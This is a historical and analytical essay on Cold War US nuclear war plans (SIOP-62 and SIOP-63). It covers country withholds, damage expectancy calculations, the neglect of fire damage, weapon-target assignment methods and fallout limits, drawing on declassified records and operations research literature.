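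In October 1963 McNamara and the Chiefs met Power in Omaha, and the chairman, now General Maxwell Taylor, had the guidance for SIOP-64 reviewed. He circulated the result in June 1964 as *Review of the SIOP Guidance* (Taylor 1964). The reviewers considered whether the United States should be able to withhold all attacks in Albania, Bulgaria and Romania, and replied that it already could, there and in every other country "for which such a requirement exists". The words "all attacks" suggest that even air defenses in those countries could be spared. It is unclear from the answer whether anyone had set the same requirement for Poland.

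The reviewers gave no political reason for choosing Albania, Romania and Bulgaria. The National Security Archive suggests that Albania was chosen because it was politically close to China, so a president sparing one might want to spare the other. The case for sparing Romania is better documented. In the autumn of 1963, its foreign minister, Corneliu Manescu, told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that Moscow had not consulted Romania during the Cuban missile crisis and had no nuclear weapons there. Rusk assured him that American planners would take this into account. Bulgaria's selection is hard to explain because it was one of Moscow's most loyal allies.

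The reviewers also considered separate options for attacking the Soviet Union, China, or targets important to NATO in the Soviet satellite countries. They thought covering every combination would require planning too many options, and that withholds already allowed the United States to attack either the Soviet Union or China alone. An attack that spared China was therefore still the joint attack with some strikes removed. The objectives were also the same for both countries.

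Withholds had another gap if the president was dead or out of reach. Under orders that Johnson approved in March 1964, senior commanders could then retaliate on their own authority after a nuclear attack on the United States, but only against the whole Sino-Soviet bloc, including countries that had not attacked. Until Johnson removed this requirement in 1968, a commander acting in the president's absence could not spare China, although the president could have.

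### How long the corrections took

In the Nixon years, the president could withhold attacks on whole countries, such as China, Poland or Romania, if those countries were not in the war. A maximum attack on China would still have used some 600 weapons, according to the National Security Archive (2005). Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had secretly visited China in July 1971 and was seeking a partnership with Beijing against Moscow. At a meeting on nuclear policy in August 1973, a reference to categories of Chinese targets apparently disturbed him, and he asked, "What are you talking about? Is this on paper?"

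China stayed in the plan for almost a decade while its partnership with the United States grew. Kristensen (2000), in *The Awakening Asian Tiger*, found that Pacific Command was refining its strike options against China while describing the country as a restraint on North Korea. In February 1981, a study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon's nuclear research body, concluded that American ideas about targeting China came almost entirely from the rivalry with the Soviet Union. It advised that, in most circumstances, the United States should not strike Chinese weapons aimed at Soviet forces, because doing so would help Moscow.

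US planners removed China from the SIOP in 1982, presumably because of the new NUWEP that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger issued that July. The military still targeted China under a separate, less prominent plan, which at first relied mainly on B-52 bombers and later increasingly on submarines. One of Kristensen's sources explained that land-based missiles fired from the United States would have to cross the Soviet Union to reach China, and Moscow might think it was under attack. A real option against China alone therefore needed weapons that could avoid that route, as well as its own target list.

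Eastern Europe came off the target list much faster. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc*, published in April 1991, a Pentagon review had removed about 1,000 targets in the region, and the plan then in effect already reflected the change. The removed targets included Soviet bases and command posts, but also steel mills in Bulgaria and tank factories in Czechoslovakia, which had never been obstacles to bombers. Most Soviet forces had left the region by then, and the US government no longer regarded the six countries as enemies. The deletions were part of wider cuts to the target list.

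| Political change | Change in the plans | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet advisers leave China, from July 1960 | Withholds for China in SIOP-63, August 1962 | 2 years |
| Same | Commanders' emergency orders no longer require an attack on the whole bloc, 1968 | about 8 years |
| Kissinger visits Beijing, July 1971 | China leaves the SIOP, 1982 | about 11 years |
| Communist governments fall in Eastern Europe, late 1989 | Eastern European targets removed, by April 1991 | under 18 months |

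The starting dates are debatable. The United States and China did not establish full diplomatic relations until January 1979, and counting from then shortens the third lag to about three and a half years. Some caution was also reasonable, since a friendly government can fall and a missile site takes years to build. But a country can stay in a contingency plan without being in the main attack, as China did after 1982.

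### Asking for the plan country by country

A reviewer could have found most of these problems by asking for the plan's results country by country, and those figures existed. Gates's draft required a summary of expected damage in each country, and in September 1961 the Chiefs showed Kennedy a chart of aiming points by country. But the released policy and briefing did not give a political reason for attacking each country alongside these figures.

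For Poland in 1961, the reviewer would ask for the number of aiming points, the expected deaths, which strikes would go ahead despite a withhold, and how late the president could still stop those strikes too. He would then ask what Poland had to do to be attacked or spared, and which civilian official had last confirmed the answer. Membership in the Soviet bloc would not be a sufficient reason to attack Poland, and the bombers' need to fly over the country would not justify striking a steel mill.

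## Calculating when a target counts as destroyed

Once an air base or a steelworks was on the target list, the staff in Omaha had to decide how many weapons to assign to it. They estimated how likely one weapon was to do the required damage, then added weapons until the calculated chance of success was high enough.

### The damage expectancy formula

*Damage expectancy* is the probability that an attack does the required damage to a target. The Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff described it as the average damage from running the same attack many times. For one weapon, it is the product of four probabilities:

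*p* = chance of surviving until launch × chance of working × chance of getting through the defenses × chance of landing close enough to do the damage

The staff divided some of these further. For a missile on alert, "working" meant reacting to the order, leaving the launcher, reaching the target area and detonating, and each step had its own probability.

A weapon that succeeds with probability *p* fails with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* such weapons succeed or fail independently, the chance that they all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the damage expectancy of the whole attack is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

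If a weapon has a 0.75 chance of arriving and, once it arrives, a 0.90 chance of doing the damage, *p* is 0.675. Raising the chance of arriving to 0.85 raises *p* to 0.765.

| Weapons | Damage expectancy, arrival 0.75 | Damage expectancy, arrival 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 76.5% |
| 2 | 89.4% | 94.5% |
| 3 | 96.6% | 98.7% |

If each weapon has a 0.75 chance of arriving, a planner who must reach 90 percent needs three weapons, because two fall 0.6 percentage points short. At 0.85, two weapons are enough for 90 percent but fall half a point short of 95 percent, so a 95 percent rule requires a third. According to Unredacted, the Joint Chiefs' report of June 1961 gives the 95 percent figure for targets that directly threatened the continental United States. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction* (2018) reports that the review of June 1964 kept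 it for the most important nuclear targets.

### Assurance of delivery in SIOP-62

Gates's 75 percent rule for arrival and 90 percent rule for damage were separate, so a planner could meet both with a combined chance of 67.5 percent, the figure for a single weapon in the first column. The guidance for SIOP-63 instead called for a 90 percent "expectation" of severe damage at bomber bases, missile sites and similar targets. If the Chiefs meant damage expectancy as the staff defined it, the same target now required three weapons, though the Chiefs allowed the staff to accept less damage if forces ran short.

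The staff also exceeded the 75 percent minimum for assurance of delivery, the chance that at least one of the weapons assigned to a target arrives. Assurance averaged 85 percent in SIOP-62, which Burr says raised the number of weapons the plan needed. In the table, by contrast, 0.85 saves a weapon because it is the chance that each individual weapon arrives. If each weapon has a 0.60 chance of arriving, two give 84 percent assurance, which satisfies a 75 percent rule but falls one point short of 85, so the planner adds a third. He needs a fourth to reach the 97 percent that Blackburn reported for some 200 aiming points.

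### What SIOP-62 left out

Kaysen had noticed that the staff's calculations did not allow for the loss of American bases. This omission made the attack look more likely to succeed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Kennedy that the staff offset it by assigning each target weapons from different kinds of bases in different places. The calculations did include a factor for bad weather and darkness, because 22 percent of the force, with 16 percent of the weapons, could not attack in all weather. They left out damage from fire and radiation, and ignoring fire made each weapon look less destructive.

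For SIOP-63, the staff argued over whether to account for weapons being destroyed before launch. SAC's representative wanted to leave these losses out. The Navy, the Marines and the Atlantic and Pacific commands wanted to include them only when estimating what the finished plan would achieve. Some doubted the figures because they came from an old intelligence estimate. General Power decided to use the figures when assigning weapons because he understood that the Joint Chiefs wanted this.

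The number of weapons planners assign depends on when they apply the factor. If half the weapons are destroyed on the ground, *p* falls from 0.675 to about 0.34. A planner who applies the factor while assigning weapons needs six instead of three for a 90 percent chance of destroying the target. Applying it only at the end leaves the assignment at three and lowers the expected chance to 71 percent.

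The formula also overstates the chance of success if weapons tend to fail together. One explosion may destroy all six bombers at an airfield, which is why it was sensible to use a mixture of bases. Weather can also make aircraft fail together. For aircraft that needed to see the target, the staff averaged the chance of success in good conditions with the chance in bad ones. If those chances are 90 and 10 percent, the average is 50 percent, and the formula gives a 75 percent chance that at least one of two aircraft succeeds. But if both fly in the same weather, that chance is 99 percent in good conditions and 19 percent in bad ones, which averages 59 percent.

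The Atlantic and Pacific representatives thought the weather factor was invalid. Power replied that nobody could prove it right or wrong and that it was better to be too pessimistic about American forces. However, the method was too optimistic when two aircraft faced the same weather.

### Vulnerability numbers and degrees of damage

The last factor in the product depends on how strong the target is, how powerful the weapon is and how far from the target it explodes. By the early 1950s, analysts working for Air Force intelligence were rating targets with *vulnerability numbers*, based on the blast needed to damage them. Burr (2004) writes in *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* that this system predicted blast damage with considerable accuracy. In a later version of the system, a letter after the number shows whether the pressure of the blast wave or the wind behind it does the damage,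 and a final digit corrects for the longer blast of larger weapons. A planner can use this code and the weapon's power to calculate how the chance of damage falls with distance. Undem (2000) describes the curve in common targeting models as lognormal in *A Random Variable Approach to Nuclear Targeting and Survivability*.

A target's number depends on the degree of damage required. Broadly, a building with *severe* damage is unusable until almost all of it is rebuilt, while one with *moderate* damage needs major repairs before it can be used again. Severe damage takes a stronger blast, so a given weapon causes it over a smaller area. Burke thought the damage standard for SIOP-62 was far too high. He wrote that the damage to some facilities at Hiroshima would not have met the standard, even though they could no longer operate at all and were never repaired.

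Accuracy matters most for strong targets. Planners measure it by *circular error probable* (CEP), the radius within which half the weapons land. If a weapon destroys everything within a radius *R*, its chance of destroying the target is 1 − 0.5^((*R*/CEP)²). When the staff prepared SIOP-63, its members' CEP figures for some all-weather aircraft ranged from 600 to 3,000 feet. If a bomb must land within 4,000 feet of a strong target to destroy it, it is almost certain to succeed with a CEP of 600 feet but has a 71 percent chance with a CEP of 3,000 feet. If it only has to land within 15,000 feet of a weak target, it is almost certain to succeed with either CEP.

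In an extreme case from a paper by the Executive Office of the President, the best Soviet missile of January 1960 had a CEP of three nautical miles and a reliability of 75 percent. The Soviet Union would have needed 33 such missiles for a 90 percent chance of subjecting a hardened target to more than 100 pounds per square inch of pressure. By the formula, each missile had only about a 7 percent chance of doing so.

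### How cautious values compound

In its rules of September 1960, the staff promised "realistic probability factors", but the services disagreed about what was realistic. SAC's representative wanted to keep the values from SIOP-62. These were a 5 percent failure rate for bombs, a deduction of 1 percent for every 100 nautical miles over unknown defenses, and another 1 percent for every 100 miles of low-level flight, for unknown hazards. Most of the other representatives wanted a 2 percent failure rate for bombs and no deduction for unknown defenses or low-level flight.

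In an invented example, a bomber flies through 1,000 nautical miles of unknown defenses, including 500 at low level. Leaving aside the risk from those defenses, it has a 0.85 chance of releasing its bomb. If the bomb works, it has a 0.90 chance of doing the intended damage.

| Factor | SIOP-62 values | Power's choices for SIOP-63 | Critics' values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets past unknown defenses | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
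| Survives low-level hazards | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bomb works | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Damage expectancy, one weapon | 62% | 69% | 75% |
| Damage expectancy, two weapons | 86% | 90% | 94% |
| Weapons needed for 90% | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Each of the SIOP-62 values looks moderate and has a reasonable defense, because bombers from a surviving Soviet base could destroy an American city. Together, however, the values add a third weapon. Nobody chose this large margin of safety, which results from being slightly cautious at every step.

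Power sometimes ruled against SAC. He dropped the deduction for low flying, halved the one for unknown defenses and accepted each command's own figure for bombing accuracy. He chose a failure rate of 2.7 percent for missile warheads instead of SAC's 5 percent. He made these rulings after the Atlantic and Pacific representatives complained in June 1961 that the existing methods gave the enemy a high chance of success and American forces a low one.

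The staff was much less cautious about fallout. When it limited radiation in friendly and satellite countries for SIOP-62, it assumed that only one weapon would explode at each aiming point, even where it had assigned several. For SIOP-63, the Chiefs told it to add up the fallout. The planners reduced the power of weapons and set them to explode higher, but in May 1962 the calculated doses at some monitoring points still exceeded the Chiefs' limits.

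Pessimistic values could also make the United States look short of weapons. Kistiakowsky warned Eisenhower that poor calculations might supply "evidence" that American forces were inadequate when the staff planned for the smaller force left after a surprise attack.

### Three weapons for a city like Nagasaki

SIOP-62's criteria required three 80-kiloton weapons to destroy a city like Nagasaki, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves"* (2004). Together, they would have had almost eleven times the explosive power of the single 22-kiloton bomb with which the United States had devastated Nagasaki. The area damaged by blast grows more slowly than explosive power, but even one 80-kiloton weapon does the same blast damage over about 2.4 times the area that the Nagasaki bomb did.

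The comparison is a little unfair to the planners, who had to allow for some weapons failing to reach their targets. Phil Walton, who worked on SAC's war plans computers in the 1970s, made this point in a comment on the Unredacted post, where he called "overkill" a stupid term. He wrote that too few of the early missiles and bombers were on alert, so planners had to aim several at each valuable target.

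But when several unreliable weapons are assigned to one target, more than one may arrive. If three weapons each have a 0.75 chance of arriving, there is an 84 percent chance that at least two arrive and a 42 percent chance that all three do. Damage expectancy does not account for this, because it measures only the chance of doing enough damage and includes no penalty for doing too much.

### Why planners left out fire

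Vulnerability numbers accounted only for blast. In *Whole World on Fire*, the Stanford historian Lynn Eden found that American planners failed to predict fire damage for more than half a century, even though fire damage from modern weapons often and predictably exceeds blast damage.

Senior officials noticed before SIOP-62 took effect that its damage calculations counted only blast. In November 1960 Gates's military assistant wrote to Power that this had perhaps raised weapons requirements "unrealistically". Kistiakowsky told Eisenhower the same month that the staff had neglected heat, fire and fallout. Burke was certain there would be many firestorms.

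The staff rejected this in a June 1961 study, much of which is still secret. They argued that firestorms "may or may not occur" and that the bomb at Nagasaki had not caused one. Theodore Postol, an MIT scientist whom Eden cites, argues that Nagasaki did have a mass fire, and that the sides and slope of its valley drew the flames uphill like a fireplace.

Others shared the staff's view that fire was unpredictable. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study for Congress reprinted by Atomic Archive, found no basis for estimating the probability of a mass fire despite intense research. But researchers had put far more work into blast. Before a Nevada test in March 1953, they made a house highly fire-resistant so they could measure what blast did to it. A blast specialist who wrote to Physics Today in support of Eden noted that the fire damage at Hiroshima and Nagasaki had annoyed some surveyors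 because it made the blast harder to assess.

As Burr summarises Eden's book, the Air Force had learned during the Second World War to define damage as blast damage, and its later research reinforced the habit. A hostile review in Physics Today, *Whole World on Fire*, instead took Eden to be alleging a conspiracy to hide fire damage.

The physicist Harold Brode challenged the claim that fire was unpredictable. In a 1983 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, he and Richard Small argued that a nuclear explosion starts so many fires at once that a large fire is sure to follow. They accepted that weather and civil defense made the details uncertain, but thought fire could be predicted as reliably as blast. Brode and his colleagues developed a method that would have let the staff add fire to its vulnerability numbers. In the early 1990s the staff's deputy director, Vice Admiral Michael Colley,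 cancelled the research, saying "Fire is gravy," by which he meant that fire added to the damage and didn't need to be measured.

Colley's view makes sense if the only aim is to guarantee a minimum of damage, but it does not help a president who wants to know how many people an attack will kill or whether a smaller weapon would be enough.

Fire doubles the damage, by an estimate that Eden considers very conservative. A 1990 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency estimated that fire damage reaches two to five times as far as blast damage, and so covers 4 to 25 times the area. In Eden's example, a 300-kiloton weapon over the Pentagon sets 40 to 65 square miles on fire within tens of minutes.

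Eden (2004), in *City on Fire*, argues that ignoring fire allowed planners to demand a far larger arsenal than they needed. The formula limits how far counting fire could have reduced the number of weapons per target. Even if fire made destruction certain whenever a weapon arrived, a target requiring a 90 percent chance of destruction would still need two weapons, instead of three, if each had a 0.75 chance of arriving. Planners could have saved more by using smaller weapons or by covering several targets with one. John Morse, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in 1957 that a Pentagon study had recommended smaller weapons after counting all their effects, and that the Pentagon had suppressed the study and destroyed every copy. The savings would have been greatest in cities, since fire does little to a runway or a buried missile.

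### What to ask for

A reviewer should ask for the value of each factor, its source and date, who chose it and who objected. The staff recorded much of this for SIOP-63, but in an appendix to a secret history finished in January 1964, seventeen months after the plan took effect.

He should also check how the number of weapons changes when each value changes. In the first example, with a 0.75 chance of arrival, a 0.90 chance of damage and a 90 percent rule, very small changes in these values can change the number of weapons needed.

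| Change | Weapons needed |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Chance of arrival rises to 0.76 | 2 |
| Chance of damage rises to 0.92 | 2 |
| Rule falls to 89% | 2 |
| Rule rises to 97% | 4 |
| Half the weapons die before launch | 6 |

Nobody in 1960 could have known a bomber's chance of crossing Soviet defenses to within one percentage point, so if a target needs a third weapon only because of a difference that small, the third weapon is worth reconsidering.

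The National Academies' *The Sensitivity of Strike Results to Preattack Planning Factors* finds wrong assumptions less damaging. It concludes that they have little effect on how well planners distribute a given number of weapons among targets, though they badly mislead planners about the result. In its model, 1,075 weapons destroy 94 percent of the value of 1,000 targets if each weapon has a 0.90 chance of success, but only 29 percent if the true chance is 0.20. The staff in Omaha, however, did not fix the number of weapons for each target in advance but added them until it reached the desired assurance of destruction, so pessimistic assumptions produced a larger attack.

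Finally, the reviewer should ask how much damage and how many deaths, including those from fire, there would be at each target if every assigned weapon arrived and worked.

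## Assigning weapons to targets

A planner can use the damage formula to work out how many weapons one target needs. He must also decide which weapons to assign to which targets, because a bomber that goes to an airfield cannot also go to a shipyard. For SIOP-63, the staff in Omaha made these assignments for nearly 2,000 aircraft and missiles. Mathematicians had begun publishing on the same problem a few years earlier, and their work helps in judging the staff's method.

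### The assignment problem

Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, give the standard form. There are *n* targets and *m* types of weapon. Target *j* has a value Vⱼ, the planner has Wᵢ weapons of type *i*, and one weapon of type *i* has a chance pᵢⱼ of destroying target *j*. He chooses xᵢⱼ, the number of weapons of type *i* to send to target *j*, in whole numbers, so as to

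minimize Σⱼ Vⱼ Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ Wᵢ for every type *i*.

The product is the chance that target *j* survives all the weapons sent to it, so the sum is the total value the planner expects to survive. The values are inputs to the formula. In Omaha they would have come from the point scores, which already included a judgment about how much a factory mattered compared with an airfield.

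Suppose three targets are worth 10, 6 and 2 points, and each weapon has a 0.7 chance of destroying its target. The first weapon aimed at the most valuable target destroys 7 points on average. A second weapon aimed at the same target adds only 0.7 × 3, or 2.1 points, because the first leaves an average of 3.

| Points added by | Target worth 10 | Target worth 6 | Target worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
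| First weapon | 7.00 | 4.20 | 1.40 |
| Second weapon | 2.10 | 1.26 | 0.42 |
| Third weapon | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

A planner with four weapons takes the four largest numbers in the table (7, 4.2, 2.1 and 1.4). He puts two weapons on the first target and one on each of the others, and expects to destroy 14.7 of the 18 points. *On Optimum Target Assignments* (den Broeder, Ellison and Emerling, 1959) gives an algorithm for this case. When the weapons are identical, placing each one where it adds the most always gives the best result, because the numbers in every column fall from top to bottom and the planner never has to accept a small gain now to reach a larger one later.

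When the weapons differ, the same rule can fail badly. Suppose a missile has a 0.9 chance of destroying a target worth 10 points and a 0.8 chance of destroying a target worth 9, while a fighter-bomber has a 0.8 chance of destroying the first target and lacks the range to reach the second. Under the rule, the planner fires the missile at the first target because that yields the largest single gain, 9 points. The fighter-bomber can then only attack the same target, which brings the expected total to 9.8. If the planner instead fires the missile at the second target and sends the fighter-bomber to the first, the expected total is 15.2.

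### Methods for mixed forces

The mathematician Merrill Flood suggested a model of this kind at a Princeton conference in March 1957, according to *Flood's Assignment Model for Small Kill Levels*, a letter published two years later. The difficulty was that the chances of survival multiply, while linear programming, the standard method for planning problems at the time, requires quantities that add.

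In *A Target-Assignment Problem*, Manne (1958) showed that a linear program would usually come close to the right answer. Ahuja and colleagues build on a formulation that Manne credited to George Dantzig, a pioneer of linear programming. It measures each weapon by how many times it halves the target's chance of survival. A weapon with a 0.5 chance of success counts as 1, one with a 0.75 chance as 2, and one with a 0.7 chance as about 1.74. These numbers can be added, so if the weapons on target *j* total yⱼ halvings and the target's value is Vⱼ, the surviving value is Vⱼ × 2^(−yⱼ). This is a smooth curve that a planner can approximate with a series of short straight lines.

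A linear program may, however, assign half a bomber to a target. In *An Optimum Allocation of Different Weapons to a Target Complex* (1963), Lemus and David accepted fractional answers when weapons far outnumbered targets. SIOP-62 had only about three weapons for each aiming point, so rounding to whole weapons could have changed the result considerably.

Hugh Everett, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses in Washington, proposed a method in which the planner sets a threshold, called a Lagrange multiplier, in points of target value. He adds weapons at each target as long as the next one would destroy more value than the threshold. In the example with three targets, a threshold of 1.3 gives the same four weapons as before. If the plan needs more weapons than he has, he raises the threshold and starts again. With several types of weapon, he sets a threshold for each. Everett (1963),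 in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, called the method "fail-safe" because any solution it produces is a true one, although it does not always produce one.

Defended targets cause trouble for this method. Suppose the defenses around a target always shoot down the first missile, so one missile destroys nothing and two might destroy 7 points. The planner assigns two missiles to this target if he requires an average gain of less than 3.5 points per missile, and none if he requires more. The total number he uses therefore jumps by two as the required gain falls past 3.5. If the number he has lies inside that gap, no required gain leads him to use exactly that many. In *Letters to the Editor* (1965), a critic denied that the method was fail-safe in simple cases where gains do not shrink steadily, and saw no way to combine the separate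 answers into a reasonable approximation.

The Pentagon nevertheless used Everett's Lagrange multipliers in a war-gaming program called QUICK. Its Command and Control Technical Center, CCTC (1978), advertised that the program would "automatically generate global strategic nuclear war plans". *The CCTC Quick-Reacting General War Gaming System (QUICK)* (Sanders, Maykrantz and Herron, 1978) describes how the program adjusted the multipliers as it worked through the target list, by comparing the rate at which it was using each group of weapons with the rate that would match the stockpile.

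QUICK also allowed for weapons that fail together, which the usual damage formula does not. The user estimated how much risk two weapons shared, for example because they were of the same type or from the same region. By the manual's formula, two weapons that each have a 70 percent chance of destroying a target have an 80 percent chance together if their correlation is 0.5, compared with 91 percent if they are independent. The program therefore tended to mix different kinds of weapons on one target, as the staff in Omaha did by hand. Sanders and colleagues admitted that part of the formula was "somewhat arbitrary" but defended it because it was fairly simple and worked. The National Military Command System Support Center, a Pentagon computing office, wrote that QUICK's plans were in a form that others could review and revise independently.

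### How large a problem computers can solve

In 1986 Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved that the general problem is NP-complete. No known method solves every problem in this class without the computing time growing explosively in the worst cases. In 2003 Ahuja and colleagues wrote that no earlier method could find a provably best assignment for 20 weapons and 20 targets. They solved a problem with 80 of each, but it took more than 16 hours, most of it spent proving that no better assignment existed. Their quick search method came within 0.0003 percent of the best answer for a problem of that size in less than a fifth of a second.

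The tests used random numbers because the real data were secret. They also show why the lack of a proof mattered in the 1960s. Without an exact answer to compare against, a planner could not tell whether his assignment for a large mixed force was excellent or mediocre.

Exact methods have since improved greatly. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, handled 10,000 targets and weapons on a laptop. Their program starts with a small collection of "patterns", each a set of weapons for one target, and finds the best combination of them. That solution gives each weapon a value, much like Everett's multipliers, and the program uses these values to look for a new pattern that would improve the result. When no such pattern remains, the program splits the problem into cases to eliminate any fractional assignments.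 Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, ran this method on a problem with 80 weapons and 80 targets from Ahuja's test set, and it took about 0.02 seconds.

SIOP-62, with about 1,060 aiming points and 3,267 weapons, was much smaller than the largest of these problems. But the standard formula leaves out much of what made the SIOP difficult. It treats each weapon's chance of success as fixed, but a bomber's chance of arriving depended on whether earlier weapons had destroyed the defenses along its route. It also leaves out timing, so the resulting plan could have one weapon explode in the path of the next, and it sets no limit on fallout.

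### Using a fixed force or filling a requirement

In the example with three targets, assigning four weapons gives the least valuable target only a 70 percent chance of being destroyed. If the guidance requires at least 90 percent at every target, the planner needs two weapons for each, which give 91 percent. The six weapons destroy an expected 16.4 points of target value.

| Rule | Weapons | Weapons on the targets worth 10, 6 and 2 | Points destroyed |
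|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gain first | 4 | 2, 1, 1 | 14.7 |
| 90 percent, in order of value until weapons run out | 4 | 2, 2, 0 | 14.6 |
| 90 percent on every target | 6 | 2, 2, 2 | 16.4 |
| Largest gain first | 6 | 3, 2, 1 | 16.6 |

With the same number of weapons, the two rules lead to almost the same destruction but very different reports about the force. A planner who looks for the largest gains can report that four weapons destroy 82 percent of the total value and that two more would raise this to 92 percent. One who has to fill the requirement reports that the force is two weapons short and must grow by half.

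Pessimistic assumptions can make a force look far too small while hardly changing its expected results. If each weapon's chance of success is 0.6 instead of 0.7, two weapons give only an 84 percent chance of destroying a target, so every target needs three and the requirement rises from six weapons to nine. The existing four weapons, assigned where they gain the most, still destroy an expected 13.4 points, about 9 percent less than before.

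The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Kennedy that the staff had scheduled weapons for SIOP-62 "until the desired assurance was obtained" at each bomb release line. The staff applied this rule to each aiming point separately, so it could assign many weapons to a city with many aiming points. Burr reports that planners assigned about 80 to the greater Moscow area.

The guidance for SIOP-63 both set the 90 percent level for the most important targets and ordered the staff to use the available forces to "maximize the achievement of the objectives of the plan". Where the staff had forces to spare, it could therefore seek more damage even after reaching the 90 percent level. The uses that the Chiefs listed for the overseas commanders' forces included raising the damage, or the confidence of destruction, at targets already under attack and striking low-priority targets.

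According to the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff, the Atlantic command's representative had asked for the smallest target list that would meet the policy, sparing use of weapons against it, and a reserve that commanders could use once they knew the results of the first attack. Such a reserve can achieve the same result with fewer weapons. If each weapon has a 70 percent chance of destroying a target, two launched together have a 91 percent chance. A commander who launches one and sends the second only if the first fails gets the same 91 percent with an average of 1.3 weapons. But he must be able to see the damage, and both the second weapon and his means of ordering its launch must survive until then. In 1962, commanders could have little confidence that the communications or most of the bombers would survive that long.

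### Assigning a sortie in SIOP-63

The staff worked on targets and forces at the same time. One division turned a list of about 12,000 installations into aiming points, assigned a trial weapon to each point and analyzed its effects. It then produced a priority list for each of the plan's three tasks, which ranged from attacks on nuclear forces to attacks in cities. The lists gave a planned damage expectancy for every point. Another division studied the aircraft and missiles that the commands had committed. To make the job manageable, the planners divided the target list at 100 degrees east longitude, a line through central Siberia and western China.

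Matching forces to targets began on 10 January 1962. The Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff describes how a planner dealt with a single sortie, the flight of one aircraft or missile:

1. He chose a sortie and took an aiming point from the priority list.
2. He analyzed the enemy defenses and drew a preliminary route.
3. If the sortie could meet the demands of the route, including the tactics for getting through and releasing the weapon, he committed it provisionally.
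4. He applied the loss factors, such as the chances of mechanical failure and of being shot down.
5. If the sortie was unlikely to arrive, he looked for improvements to the flight.
6. If it still failed, he found another sortie for the aiming point and, if possible, another aiming point for the sortie.

The planners reassessed the damage expectancy at each point as they added weapons. They had largely finished by 19 April, but they kept making changes until late May because of new high-priority installations. The work was repetitive because one aircraft could have different targets under different attack options, and the plan included 1,712 aircraft. The staff had no authority to hire more people, so its members worked longer days.

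This procedure resembles the rule of taking the largest gain first and has the same weakness. A planner who gives a top target the first suitable missile may leave a less valuable target to an aircraft that cannot reach it. The swap in the last step corrects only sorties that fail. Ahuja and colleagues' search program also exchanged weapons that were already effective against their assigned targets, in chains of up to eight targets, whenever the exchange reduced the total surviving value. The staff's history describes no comparable search.

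The order in which the staff assigned the forces mattered for the same reason. For SIOP-62 it had assigned ballistic missiles first, then forces at forward bases, then those in the United States, following the order in which they would arrive over enemy territory. For SIOP-63, General Power put SAC's forces and the Polaris submarines ahead of the overseas commanders' forces, which gave SAC and Polaris first choice of targets. The Pacific commander objected, and Power replied, sensibly, that the Chiefs might take the overseas forces away for other emergencies, so the plan could not depend on them completely.

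Computers did some of this work, mainly where the task was to sort or compare large numbers of entries.

| Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Grouping neighboring installations into target islands | Computer |
| Finding the fewest aiming points that met the damage criteria | Computer |
| Choosing the loss factors | Committees, with Power deciding disputes |
| Counting the alert force | Each commander, by his own judgment |
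| Setting the order of the forces | Power |
| Matching sorties to aiming points | Planners, one sortie at a time |
| Writing detailed flight plans | The commands that owned the aircraft and missiles |
| Resolving conflicts in time over target | Computer, after planners had checked the data |

The planners put the details of each sortie on two machine-readable cards. One held the weapon, the target and the delivery tactics, and the other held the route, including the main turning points and the time of arrival. Each command used the cards to write flight plans from takeoff to the landing base and sent the data back to Omaha in late May. A computer then checked for aircraft and missiles that would reach their targets at dangerous times, and the staff printed the corrected times on the strike timing sheets.

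The timing run, the most automated step, came last. It could keep two bombers from destroying each other, but people had already decided to send both. The staff did not always use the machine results it had, and Kistiakowsky found that it had substituted judgment for them in SIOP-62.

### The fallout limits

The staff checked the Joint Chiefs' radiation limits for friendly, neutral and satellite countries by calculating doses at monitor points in those countries. Mathematically, each monitor point adds a constraint to the assignment problem: the total dose from all weapons must stay below the limit at that point.

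Suppose that, in the example with three targets, each weapon on the target worth 10 adds two units of radiation at a friendly town, each weapon on the target worth 6 adds one, and weapons on the third target add none. The limit is four units. The best assignment of four weapons would produce five units, so the planner moves one weapon from the first target to the second. The dose falls to four units, and the planner can show his superiors that the limit reduces the expected destruction from 14.7 points to 13.9.

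If the planner must also reach 90 percent damage at every target, he cannot follow both instructions without changing the weapons. Two weapons on each target produce six units, and using fewer leaves at least one target below 90 percent.

The planners in Omaha first tried to reduce fallout by setting weapons to explode higher. An explosion high enough to keep the fireball off the ground lifts far less soil and causes much less local fallout, but it is less effective against hardened targets. Sources differ on whether this kept SIOP-62, the first plan, within the radiation limits. The Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff wrote in its history of the second plan that SIOP-62 stayed within them because the staff had set many weapons to burst in the air. Burr found in the history of the first plan that the radiation would have exceeded the limits. Both could be true, since the staff had counted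 only one weapon per aiming point.

For SIOP-63 the staff had to calculate the cumulative fallout. Reducing the weapons' yields and raising the burst heights as far as possible did not bring every dose below the limit. The planners also changed the tactics and the choice of aircraft or missile, and investigated further withholds and attacks below the planned level of effort. Under some conditions the plan still exceeded the limits, but censors deleted the passages of the released history that showed by how much and in which countries. The calculations left out fallout from Soviet weapons exploding nearby.

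Burr suggests that the fallout limits may have conflicted with the damage goals, and that the damage goals took priority. The guidance allowed the staff to accept less damage when the available forces could not achieve the prescribed level, but apparently not when those forces could achieve it only by exceeding a fallout limit.

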